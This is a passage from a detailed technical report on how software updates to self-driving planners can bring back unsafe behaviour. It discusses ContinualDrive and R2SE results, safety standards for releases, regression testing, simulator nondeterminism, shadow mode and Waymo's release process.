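| Adapter, always on | 0.5 | 0 | Old network | Training 0.6% to 1.6% of the number of weights in Li and colleagues' planners |
| Experts with a correct router | 1 | 0 | One network per condition | 3 to 5.6 milliseconds per image for routing in Muralidhara and colleagues' tests |
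| Pass-to-fail penalty | At least 0.9 | 0 | Cases that the deployed version passes | Checking those cases during training |

### Improving a planner on its hardest cases

A developer often wants to improve a planner on a few difficult situations and leave the rest alone. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, R2SE, that combines several of the techniques above. It starts with an end-to-end planner trained to imitate human driving and selects the hardest 1% of its training scenes. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the planner proposes paths, a simulator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Training changes only a set of adapters. It also continues to reward imitation and mixes in ordinary scenes, so R2SE relies partly on replay.

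The main test used 12,146 recorded scenarios, in which other traffic repeated its recorded movements. The score, out of 100, combines avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping a safe time gap, comfort and progress along the route. The original planner scored 87.0, EWC 88.6 and R2SE 91.6. Reinforcement learning on the whole planner matched R2SE's collision-avoidance score of 99.0 but made the car too cautious, and its progress score was 80.9, compared with 86.8 for R2SE.

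Liu and colleagues also counted the test cases in which performance fell after the update. By their measure, R2SE reduced forgetting by 41% relative to full reinforcement-learning tuning. EWC needed much more computation than R2SE. It protected ordinary driving well but left more of the hard cases unsolved than any other method. The braking model has the same trade-off, because the penalty that protects the pedestrian also stops the bag's value from reaching 0.

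Choosing when to use the old planner accounts for 1.9 of the 4.6 points R2SE gained. Without that choice, it scored 89.7. At the best setting, each planner handled about half the scenes. The paper is inconsistent about how the switch works. In the text, R2SE returns to the old planner when the adapters are uncertain, but in the printed algorithm it uses the adapters when their disagreement is high. These rules would put different planners in control, so anyone who wanted to use R2SE in a car would first have to settle which one to follow.

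R2SE did not prevent every regression either. In a second, closed-loop test with 220 difficult scenarios, the overall driving score rose from 84.21 to 86.28. The success rate improved for overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, but fell from 58.75% to 53.33% for merging.

### What if the company still has all its data?

A company that still has its old data doesn't have to train on new data alone. Witte and colleagues describe adding new examples to the old dataset and retraining from scratch as common practice, and Kalb calls training on all the relevant data the safest way to update. One could therefore argue that the worst forgetting in these experiments comes from a shortcut that a well-equipped company can avoid.

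Kalb cites a 2020 figure of 70,000 GPU-hours for each full retraining of Tesla's Autopilot, and estimates the price on a commercial cloud service at about $255,000. That is not much for a company with a large fleet, and 1,000 GPUs could finish in about three days. Current models may need far more computing, but even then its cost alone is a weak reason to risk losing safe behaviour instead of retraining in full.

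Access to the data is a bigger obstacle for some developers. One test car can produce about 19 terabytes an hour if it records every sensor, so companies have to choose what to keep. European and Chinese privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. A carmaker may buy a trained perception system without its training data, and a developer that starts from someone else's vision-language model usually cannot retrain it on the original data. Developers without the original data can replay only the examples they collect themselves.

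A company that keeps all its old driving logs could still cause forgetting, because some stages of training may not use them. Reinforcement learning, for example, often comes after imitation learning and concentrates on selected failures. Liu and colleagues found that repeated tuning of this kind lowered their planner's score by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

Full retraining does not prevent other regressions. When the braking model without a pedestrian feature had one pedestrian and one bag to learn from, the best compromise was 0.5 for both. If the engineers keep the pedestrian and add eight more bags, the best compromise falls to 0.1, and the model barely brakes for the pedestrian even though no data was deleted. A real network has far more capacity, but the balance of the data still affects which errors it makes.

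Old data also cannot protect behaviour that depends on how separate parts of the software interact. In Waymo's school-bus case, a prediction network that had forgotten nothing could still have triggered the older rule against blocking buses.

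## How should an update be judged against the version on the road?

No training method rules out every regression, so a developer has to decide which ones to accept. One standard requires the update to be safer overall than the deployed version. A stricter standard also requires it to keep every important safe behaviour. An update that fixes 80 failures and causes 30 new ones is safer overall if all the failures are equally serious, but it may still have lost an important safe behaviour.

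### The case for overall safety

The usual argument for judging an update by its total harm comes from the debate about replacing human drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) starts from the principle that, other things being equal, people should reduce deaths and injuries on the road if they can keep most of the benefits of driving. By the same reasoning, a company that holds back a safer release exposes people to preventable harm. A rule that protects every old behaviour could block such a release because it performs one rare manoeuvre worse.

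Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, disagree with this view but describe two influential versions of it. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, a condition now known as positive risk balance. The same year, a report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea of deploying cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers, on the grounds that any measurable fall in deaths was a reason to deploy sooner.

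The case for accepting an imperfect self-driving car compares it with a human driver. The alternative to an update is the deployed version, which can stay on the road while engineers repair the new one. Rejecting an update for two weeks loses two weeks of its benefits, so the case for accepting a known regression is weaker than the case for accepting an imperfect car. The case for accepting the regression is stronger if the deployed version has a dangerous fault, as Waymo's did in the school-bus case.

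### The case against moving risk between road users

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the total number of deaths does not show who bears the risk. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the United States drives itself and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects that the public would not accept this. In a less extreme example, robotaxi passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to pedestrians triples.

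These examples are partly predictions about public opinion, and a defender of overall safety can reply that an unpopular policy may still be right. Koopman concedes that protecting each group may save somewhat fewer lives at first, but then nobody has to decide how many passengers' lives are worth one pedestrian's. He proposes minimum requirements, including average harm no worse than that of human drivers, no substantive increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users, and compliance with road rules. A car has to meet all of them, however well it does on any one. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, also recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

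There are also legal and practical reasons to protect particular behaviours. Courts judge each crash separately, and in Koopman and Widen's words, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If an update causes a crash that the previous release would have avoided, the victim's lawyers could presumably use the previous release as evidence that the crash was preventable. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a regression also reaches every car that receives the update, so it could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws the release.

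That regression could easily have failed to show up in an overall figure, because the violations were rare and caused no collisions. The August release could have reduced collisions and still made boarding a school bus more dangerous.

Koopman's rule protects groups of people, so it can allow an update to fail a pedestrian scenario that the deployed version passed. Improvements in other scenarios may keep the overall risk to pedestrians from rising. The rule also usually compares the update with a human driver. If the deployed version is ten times safer than a human driver around cyclists and the update is only five times safer, the update meets that baseline even though it doubles the risk to cyclists. The rule protects against regressions only if its baseline is the deployed version.

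In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues use the deployed planner as the baseline that no update may fall below. They also cite a 2023 method by Cao and colleagues that requires new data never to make a driving policy worse. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* sets a less demanding goal for industrial neural networks in general, which is "as few regressions as possible" in systems that need high reliability.

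If no group's risk may ever rise above its level in the deployed version, engineers cannot shift risk from one group of road users to another. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that automated cars distribute risk between road users in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. A strict rule would forbid that change, and the first release would set the distribution of risk for all later ones. The European Commission's report also recommends that automated cars help to correct existing inequalities in risk, which could require a slightly higher risk for passengers.

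The rule also depends on how finely the developer divides people and situations into groups. If engineers check 200 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten groups will appear to have got worse even if nothing has changed. Koopman's wording seems to have become more tolerant. Slides by Koopman (2024) say "Avoid increasing any group's risk", while the later essay rules out only a "substantive" increase. Neither gives a numerical limit.

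Waymo's published standard falls between the two. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company approves a change if it creates no unreasonable risk. That allows some regressions, and how many depends on how much risk Waymo considers reasonable.

### One update, 10,000 scenarios

Suppose a developer tests both versions on 10,000 simulated scenarios. The deployed version fails 200 and the update fails 150, so the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The update fixes 80 of the old failures but introduces 30 new ones. All 30 involve pedestrians at night, and the update fixes none of the old failures in those conditions.

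| Scenarios | Number | Deployed version fails | Update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 40 (10%) |
| All others | 9,600 | 190 (2.0%) | 110 (1.1%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 150 (1.5%) |

The failure rate for pedestrians at night has quadrupled, and chance is not a plausible explanation. If the 30 new failures had been spread randomly across the 9,800 scenarios that the deployed version passed, only about one would have involved a pedestrian at night.

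Someone who cares only about total harm might also reject this update. Comparing 200 failures with 150 treats them all as equally harmful, but hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than scraping a parked car. If a night-time pedestrian failure does *w* times as much harm as any other, the deployed version's total harm is 190 + 10*w* and the update's is 110 + 40*w*. The update does more harm once *w* exceeds about 2.7.

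The comparison also depends on the mix of scenarios. Pedestrians at night make up 4% of this test set, but test designers choose that share, and it may differ from the share on the road. With equal weights, the update has the lower failure rate only if these situations make up less than 10% of what the cars encounter, so it could be better in a quiet suburb and worse in a district full of bars. Waymo's safety board can limit a release to certain conditions, and a developer could similarly release this update only for daytime driving and keep the deployed version for the night.

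### Why some cases flip by chance

The negative flip rate is the number of pass-to-fail cases divided by the number of tests. In this example it is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. Demanding a rate of zero may be unreasonable, because a network can fail cases that its predecessor passed even if the engineers have changed nothing on purpose.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences were split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%.

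An update can fail cases that the old version passed because training rewards a low average error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that training does not constrain what the model does with any particular example. Many sets of weights give almost the same average error but make mistakes on different examples. The starting weights and the random order of the training examples determine which set the training reaches. The new network can easily fail a case that the old one only just passed.

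Even a much more accurate model can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate one, the new model still got about 3% of the images wrong that AlexNet had got right. They then tried training methods that discourage these new errors, called negative flips. For two training runs of one smaller classifier, the best method for a single network reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many weights.

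A rule of zero flips would therefore reject most updates, including a fresh training run of the deployed version. Engineers can instead measure a noise floor. They train the update twice with the same data and settings but different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and count the scenarios in which the two results differ. If the update differs from the deployed version in about as many scenarios, the count is not evidence that the new data or method changed anything.

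However, a flip can be dangerous even when the total number of flips is within the noise floor. Every car will run the same weights, so if the network fails to stop for a child, every car has that fault, whether it came from the new data or an unlucky seed. Engineers should therefore compare the total number of flips with the noise floor but examine each serious flip individually. They can rerun the scenario with small changes, such as a slightly slower pedestrian. If the update fails only one exact version, the case was probably borderline, but if it fails most of them, the update has lost a behaviour that the version on the road still has.

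### How ContinualDrive compares versions

*ContinualDrive*, published in November 2026, applies these ideas to driving planners. Li and colleagues simulated a series of updates with nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving that comes with a simulator. They used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and began each series with a version that they treated as deployed. They then trained it on seven groups of scenes, one after another, and treated the result of each stage as a possible release. The groups were named after:

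- crossing junctions with traffic lights
- following another car
- cornering hard
- driving near several vehicles
- waiting for pedestrians
- passing pick-up and drop-off areas
- standing in traffic.

They updated each of the two planners in four ways: training all the weights, training only adapters, training adapters with replay, and training adapters with gradient projection. They ran each combination in three series, two in the order above with different seeds and one in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs.

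The open-loop measure is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one, over 5,120 samples. For the closed-loop tests, the planner drove through 56 simulated 20-second scenarios, eight from each group. Each scenario gets a driving score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. The planner passes if the car causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction, and makes at least a fifth of the expected progress. The simulator gives the same result every time for the same planner, so any flip between pass and fail comes from a change in the planner.

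Researchers who study forgetting usually compare the final model with the model just after it learned each group. A company needs to know how the final model compares with the one already in its cars. *ContinualDrive* measures both, using three averages of the score:

- **Change when just learned:** the score on a group just after training on it, minus the deployed version's score, averaged over all seven groups.
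- **Backward transfer:** the final score on a group minus the score just after training on it, averaged over the first six groups. A negative value means forgetting.
- **Final change:** the final score minus the deployed version's score, averaged over all seven groups.

They are related by an identity:

final change = change when just learned + 6/7 × backward transfer

For each group, the final change is the change up to the moment of learning plus the change afterwards. No training follows the seventh group, so its later change is zero. The average final change across all seven groups is therefore the average change up to the moment of learning plus 6/7 of the average later change across the first six.

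For PlanTF, averaged over its 12 runs, the change when just learned was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007. The identity gives a final change of about −0.136, which differs from the reported −0.135 because of rounding. Someone who looked only at backward transfer would conclude that the updates had done no harm. For Diffusion Planner with adapters, by contrast, most of the decline in the main series came from forgetting. Its final change was −0.505 and its backward transfer was −0.517, so forgetting accounts for about −0.44 of the final change and the change when just learned for about −0.06.

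Backward transfer can be near zero even when many individual results change. The PlanTF runs included 576 combinations of a run and a scenario from an earlier group. Between learning the group and the end of the run, 116 of these went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass.

### What happened to the updated planners

Open-loop error was a poor guide to whether an update was ready for release. The final planner had a better open-loop error than the deployed version in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. With replay, for example, PlanTF's average distance from the recorded path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres in the main series, while its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. In the six runs where the update would have passed an open-loop test, it failed 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed version passed, and passed 2 to 8 of the 24 that the deployed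 version failed.

Small errors can build up only in closed-loop tests, where the planner continues from wherever its last mistake put the car. Open-loop tests can still reveal a severe failure. When Diffusion Planner's driving score fell to 0.318 after training with adapters, its open-loop error rose from about 3 metres to 11.

None of the 24 core runs measurably improved on the deployed version in closed loop. Li and colleagues checked two measures, the driving score and the share of passes, with two kinds of simulated traffic. None of the resulting 96 confidence intervals was entirely above zero. Some updates may still have helped, because a test with 56 scenarios can reliably detect only large changes, of about 0.17 in PlanTF's score and 0.14 in Diffusion Planner's. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would take roughly 60 to 90 scenarios per group instead of eight. In further runs with LoRA adapters,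 four updates finished above the deployed version, but by at most 0.022, which this test cannot distinguish from chance.

Replay shows how a small test can mislead. On the 56 scenarios, Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.828 against the deployed version's 0.823, and it broke one scenario and fixed two. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, it scored 0.820 against 0.851 and passed 547 instead of 558. The smaller test had not ruled out such a drop, since its confidence interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 0.042 to a gain of 0.062. Even in the smaller test, the score fell in 32 scenarios and rose in only 7, mostly by small amounts, and the average was lower when the simulated traffic reacted to the car, at 0.784 against 0.829.

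Each method ran twice in the same order with different seeds, so the pass-to-fail counts can be compared with a noise floor. The table gives the results on the 56 scenarios after the main series.

| Method | PlanTF: broken / fixed | PlanTF: differ between seeds | Diffusion Planner: broken / fixed | Diffusion Planner: differ between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 4 | 14 / 3 | 8 |
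| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 8 | 28 / 2 | 5 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 6 | 1 / 2 | 1 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 13 | 1 / 3 | 5 |

Training all of PlanTF's weights changed the result in 23 scenarios, far more than the four that differed between seeds. With gradient projection, 12 results changed and 13 differed between seeds, so the number of changes is no evidence that the update had a real effect. The direction of the changes is at most weak evidence. Nine were for the worse and three for the better, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. One pair of seeds also gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds.

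### Damage from a single update

Most of Diffusion Planner's forgetting with adapters came from training on the last group in the main series, the scenes named after standing in traffic. Before that training, the planner's driving score showed no detectable loss against the deployed version. The training then cut the score by about 0.47. With replay or gradient projection, training on the same group changed the score by less than 0.01.

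Li and colleagues also ran the groups in a third order, with this group fourth. The planner's open-loop error rose from 3.9 to 12.6 metres after the fourth group and returned to 3.7 after the fifth. By the end, the driving score had fallen modestly, from 0.823 to 0.770. A company that compared only the last release with the first would hardly have noticed a problem, but any cars that received the fourth release would have driven with the damaged planner. Each release therefore needs a comparison with the version it replaces, as well as with the original.

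An update can also worsen driving that it wasn't meant to change. During the updates, the planners never trained on the benchmark's eighth group, high-speed driving. Diffusion Planner passed all eight high-speed scenarios before the main series. After training with adapters alone, it passed one. After training with replay, it still passed all eight, but its average score fell from 0.984 to 0.934.

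### How much was due to learning in sequence?

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained each planner on all seven groups mixed together, with the same total amount of training. This mixed training recovered different amounts of the loss depending on the planner and the method.

| Planner and method | Deployed version | Groups in turn | All groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
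| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.459 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 0.823 | 0.538 | 0.742 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Mixing the groups removed almost the entire loss for Diffusion Planner with adapters, but only about half of it for PlanTF with adapters. The planners trained on everything together still failed between 1 and 11 of the scenarios that the deployed version passed, depending on the planner, the method and the simulated traffic.

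### How far the results apply

The benchmark is a simulation with two small planners. They receive a list of surrounding objects and a map instead of camera images, so the results do not cover regressions in perception or in end-to-end systems. Neither planner's "deployed" version was in use in a car. Li and colleagues trained the PlanTF version themselves, and it passed only 32 of the 56 scenarios, so no company would have put it on the road. The Diffusion Planner version came from that planner's developers and passed 48.

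The group names are also unreliable. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the type in the name, and most of the training scenes for "following another car" had no car in front. So a loss in one group does not show that the planner lost a particular skill. The 630-scenario test is larger but not independent, because it includes the original 56 scenarios and draws the rest from the same pool of development data. Its results have no published confidence intervals.

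The training procedure may have produced worse updates than a company would. All the methods used the same learning rate, and the benchmark kept the last version from each stage without checking whether an earlier one was better. It also did not average each network's weights over the course of training, a common technique that might have prevented Diffusion Planner's collapse. A company would normally adjust these settings and discard failed attempts, so the lack of improvement in these 24 runs does not mean that commercial updates rarely make driving safer.

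## What can scenario tests and trial releases catch?

The planners in *ContinualDrive* drove only in a simulator, but companies also test on tracks and public roads. These later tests are more realistic, but they cover fewer situations and a failure can hurt someone. Waymo's August 2025 release, which made cars pull away from stopped school buses too early, passed every test the company ran.

### Fixed regression suites

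A regression suite is a fixed list of scenarios, each with a rule for passing, that every candidate release must run. Engineers often add a scenario after a failure so that a repaired fault cannot return unnoticed.

A test suite can only catch what its rules measure. For example, the August release would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped for a school bus. Waymo has not disclosed which school-bus tests it ran.

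Scenario tests can miss cases that an update has made worse, depending on how they are scored. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo tests scenarios in which another road user creates the danger. Each scenario counts for or against the release, according to whether the new version does better or worse than a model of an attentive human driver, and each group of scenarios has a minimum score. A gain in one scenario can therefore offset a loss in another from the same group. The new version can also do worse in a scenario than the deployed version and still beat the human model. Engineers have to compare the two versions directly to catch such cases.

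Scenario suites also become outdated. A suite written for city streets would contain few freeway ramp closures, the kind of scene that Waymo's cars mishandled in April 2026.

A scene that the car handled badly becomes training data, and if that scene is also in the test suite, the update may pass because it has learned that scene. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing on similar scenes kept out of training, such as a different school bus on a different street. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner trained inside replayed recordings. Such a planner could do well in replay tests by relying on traffic that never reacts. Waymo puts some of the measures that guide its development in a separate "hillclimbing report", which informs the release decision but is not one of the twelve criteria.

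### Choosing tests when the full suite is too slow

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per scenario in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. At that rate, 10,000 scenarios take 90 days on one machine, or 22 hours on 100 machines. A developer without that many machines has to choose which tests to run first, or which to skip.

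Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tested a method called CRISP, which starts with the tests that the deployed version passed by the smallest margins. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and never came closer than 25, its margin is 5 metres. When several car models have similar margins in the same scenario, CRISP can run only the model with the smallest margin and use that result for the others.

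The experiment used simulated cruise control and lane keeping in seven car models and 22 road scenarios. The original software passed all 224 tests. The team made five harmful updates, one of which limited cruise control to 10% of its braking force. After each update, between 7 and 46 tests failed. The two baselines for ordering the tests were random order and AP-DISC, an existing method that starts with tests in which the controller's output changes abruptly.

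| Average over five updates | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed to find the first failure | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| How early the failures appear (0 to 1, higher is earlier) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

CRISP was best at finding the failures as a group, but AP-DISC found the first failure at least as quickly as CRISP for every update. For an update that halved the following distance, CRISP needed nine tests to find the first failure, while random order needed 2.8 on average.

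At the setting that skipped the most tests, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and found 78.8% of the failures. A failure in a skipped test counted as found if the test standing in for it failed. Depending on the update, CRISP missed between none and 68% of the failures, and it missed the largest share when an update made lane keeping plan fewer steps ahead. The reported times do not add up, since the full set is listed as taking 59 hours but its two parts as taking about 15 and 9.5 hours.

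These results may not carry over to learned planners. The updates broke 8% to 36% of the relevant tests, so even running the tests in random order found a failure quickly, whereas retraining a network might break one test in thousands. The tests that a network only just passes are also the most likely to fail by chance after retraining. Sorting by margin would run those tests first and would not reach a behaviour that the old version performed comfortably and the new one has lost until late in the list.

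### Recorded drives and reacting traffic

Replaying a recorded drive works as a test as long as the new version drives much as the recorded car did. If the new version brakes earlier for a pedestrian, the car behind keeps to its recorded speed and may run into it, so the test can record a collision even though braking earlier may be an improvement.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether simulated traffic reacts to what is in its way. They rebuilt recorded street scenes in 3D and had four end-to-end planners drive through them, first with replayed traffic and then with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the planner's fault occurred in 195 runs with replayed traffic and 9 with braking traffic. Nearly all of these collisions in replayed traffic were rear-end collisions. Collisions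 that were the planner's fault rose from 113 runs to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

Engineers cannot simply ignore rear-end collisions, even though the scoring rule in *AETHER* does not fault the planner when a faster vehicle hits it from behind. An update that brakes for no reason, as Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 did in some cars, can cause such collisions. But only 6% of the rear-end collisions followed hard braking by the planner, so most of them probably came from the replay.

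Simulated traffic that reacts to the car depends on a model of how people drive, and that model can be wrong. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the car departed from the recording, learned traffic models caused far fewer collisions than replay, but still many more than when the car followed the recording. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites work by Hagedorn and colleagues, who tested planners after replacing a simple car-following formula with learned traffic. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. An update could therefore score higher than the deployed version with one traffic model and lower with another.

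Testing an end-to-end system also requires camera images from places where the recording car never drove. The *AETHER* software generates these images and flags when the car has strayed too far for them to be reliable. The limits are 2 or 3 metres to the side, depending on the planner, or 10 degrees off the recorded heading. When other traffic reacted to the car, 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened within those limits. In the rest, either the driving or the images could have been the cause. Even on the recorded path, one planner scored lower on object detection with generated images (0.265) than with real ones (0.380).

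### When the same test gives different results

The simulator in *ContinualDrive* gives the same result each time it runs the same planner, but many simulators do not. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated benchmark scenarios in CARLA without changing the scenarios or the driving system. The result differed between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios, and avoiding other vehicles was one of the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results.

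The driving software can also make results vary between runs of the same scenario. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario 20 times with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and it avoided a collision in 16 runs. Apollo's planner always gives the same plan for the same input, but its other parts run at the same time and their timing varies, so the planner receives slightly different input in each run.

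Suppose the deployed version and the update both avoid a collision in 80% of runs of a scenario. If engineers run each version once, there is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance that the deployed version passes and the update fails, even though both are equally likely to avoid the collision. Engineers need to repeat such a scenario many times and compare the failure rates, which adds to the cost of testing.

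Huai and colleagues record the input that the planner received during a failed simulation and feed it to the planner again. This reliably reproduced all 658 collision failures in their test set and took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the simulations. But the recorded input stays the same even if an updated planner makes a different choice, so the method can show whether the planner repeats a bad decision but not how the new drive would end.

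Another approach is to run each test in several simulators and prioritize the results on which they agree (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025). This should reduce false alarms, though it could hide a real failure that only one simulator models well.

### Searching for differences between versions

In differential testing, engineers run the deployed version and the update in the same scenes and search for scenes where they behave differently. This can reveal regressions that nobody thought to test for. The main difficulty is deciding whether a difference is a regression or an improvement. For example, if the old version waits at a junction and the new one goes, the new one may be reckless or the old one may have been too cautious.

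*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoCoMagic, a tool that compares two versions of a driving system using rules about how driving should change when a scene changes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears ahead or it starts to rain. CoCoMagic runs both versions in the original scene and the changed one, and measures how far each version breaks the rule. It then keeps the scenes where the versions differ most, alters and combines them, and repeats the process.

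They used it on InterFuser, an end-to-end research system, and compared the original with a version retrained on additional data. In one CARLA scene, they added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original version slowed and stopped, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

The team ran each method ten times, with about 500 simulations per run. The average difference between versions was 1.55 in the scenes that CoCoMagic found, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard evolutionary search. CoCoMagic also found a larger number of distinct differences at most settings, but the standard search found more when the scenes had to be very unlike each other and mild differences counted.

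The retrained version tended to do worse when the car was moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on its left, and better when it was moving slowly in the dark. Four industry experts rated descriptions like these 3.8 out of 5 for helping them decide what to test.

The rules do not always distinguish losses in safety from gains. Suppose the old version approaches a crossing at 40 km/h and slows to 30 when a pedestrian appears, while the new one approaches at 20 and stays at 20. The new version breaks the rule because it does not slow down, even though it is slower both with and without the pedestrian. Yousefizadeh and colleagues treat a broken rule as evidence about one safety property and leave the release decision to people. Experts can also disagree, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that their verdicts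 on driving tests depend on their experience and can be subjective.

The search looks for extreme cases, so the number of differences it finds is not a failure rate. When the team started from recorded scenes and penalised departures from them, it found 34% fewer distinct differences than with neither restriction, and they were 35% less severe on average. Of the 412 candidate differences in CoCoMagic's main runs, 53 were simulator noise and disappeared when the team repeated the test.

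### Tests in real vehicles

On a closed track, engineers can check whether the new software runs fast enough on the car's computer and whether the brakes respond as the planner predicts. They can also repeat a dangerous manoeuvre with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. But each run requires a car, a crew and a staged scene, so track tests can cover only a few scenarios. The school-bus fault arose only when the software wrongly predicted what the bus would do, so a parked bus on a track might not have triggered it.

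Shadow mode is differential testing in ordinary traffic, where the deployed version drives and the new one only plans. It could have caught the school-bus fault. The deployed version would have stayed behind the bus while the new one planned to drive on, and engineers who reviewed disagreements near school buses would have seen a pattern. Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened next, because the car never follows the new plan. If the new software tends to drift out of its lane, the deployed version keeps returning the car to the centre, so the drift never builds up. None of Waymo's twelve criteria mentions shadow mode, so it is unclear whether the company relies on it.

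In a supervised road test, the new software drives and a person takes over if necessary. Other road users react to what the software does, but a takeover prevents testers from seeing how the situation would have ended. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo simulates these missing outcomes, and that its predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of close calls. The prediction therefore depends partly on how well the simulator models other people's reactions. Supervised testing is also too slow to reveal most rare faults.

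### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout limits how many cars have a fault while the company looks for it. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo writes a rollout plan for each release and adds monitoring at the start. This works best for frequent faults, such as the false collision warnings in FSD Beta 10.3.

Rare faults can easily get through a trial release. If Waymo had given the August release to 5% of a fleet driving two million miles a week, those cars would have covered 200,000 miles in two weeks. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 15%. In fact, the first known event came only after the release had reached most of the fleet. Timing matters too, since cars that run a new release during the school holidays will encounter few school buses.

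A rollback returns the cars to an earlier release. It can be quicker than preparing a fix, but it cannot begin until someone notices the fault. It also brings back any faults the update had fixed, and the old software may not work with newer maps or other parts that have changed since.

### What companies publish and what outsiders can check

In *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo said that no self-driving company had previously published its safety process in this much detail. The process is older than that publication, since slides by Victor (2021) describe a review of each new Waymo software release against targets set in advance.

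According to the 2025 paper, each test method at Waymo has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to draft a recommendation, and the safety board decides. No criterion automatically outweighs the others, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment. Waymo also has employees who check its safety case independently of those who run the tests.

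Waymo can use driving by earlier releases as evidence for a new release if it considers that driving still relevant. This judgement is especially important after retraining, because a network with different weights drove the earlier miles. Favarò and colleagues do not give a rule for deciding whether earlier driving is still relevant.

Outsiders can check some of the results after deployment. The release notes for Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub (Waymo, 2025) provide downloadable safety data, earlier versions of the files and explanations of changes in method. The data published on 16 September 2025 covered driving up to June, so they could not show any effect of the August release. To judge a particular update, an outsider would also need to know which release each car was running and how the old and new releases had done in the tests.

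Among other developers, Favarò and colleagues point to the self-driving truck companies Aurora, which has published the structure of its safety case, and Gatik, which has committed to having its safety assessment validated. Outsiders can run Baidu's open-source Apollo software themselves, as Huai and colleagues did. But Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan use a commercial version, which may not have the faults found in the open-source one.

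## How many miles would show that a new version is no less safe?

Road testing would show whether a new version is at least as safe as the previous one if the new version could drive far enough before the next one replaced it. The distance needed depends on how rare the measured event is and how small a change the developer wants to detect.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose crashes of a given kind happen independently, at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a car drives *n* miles without such a crash, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

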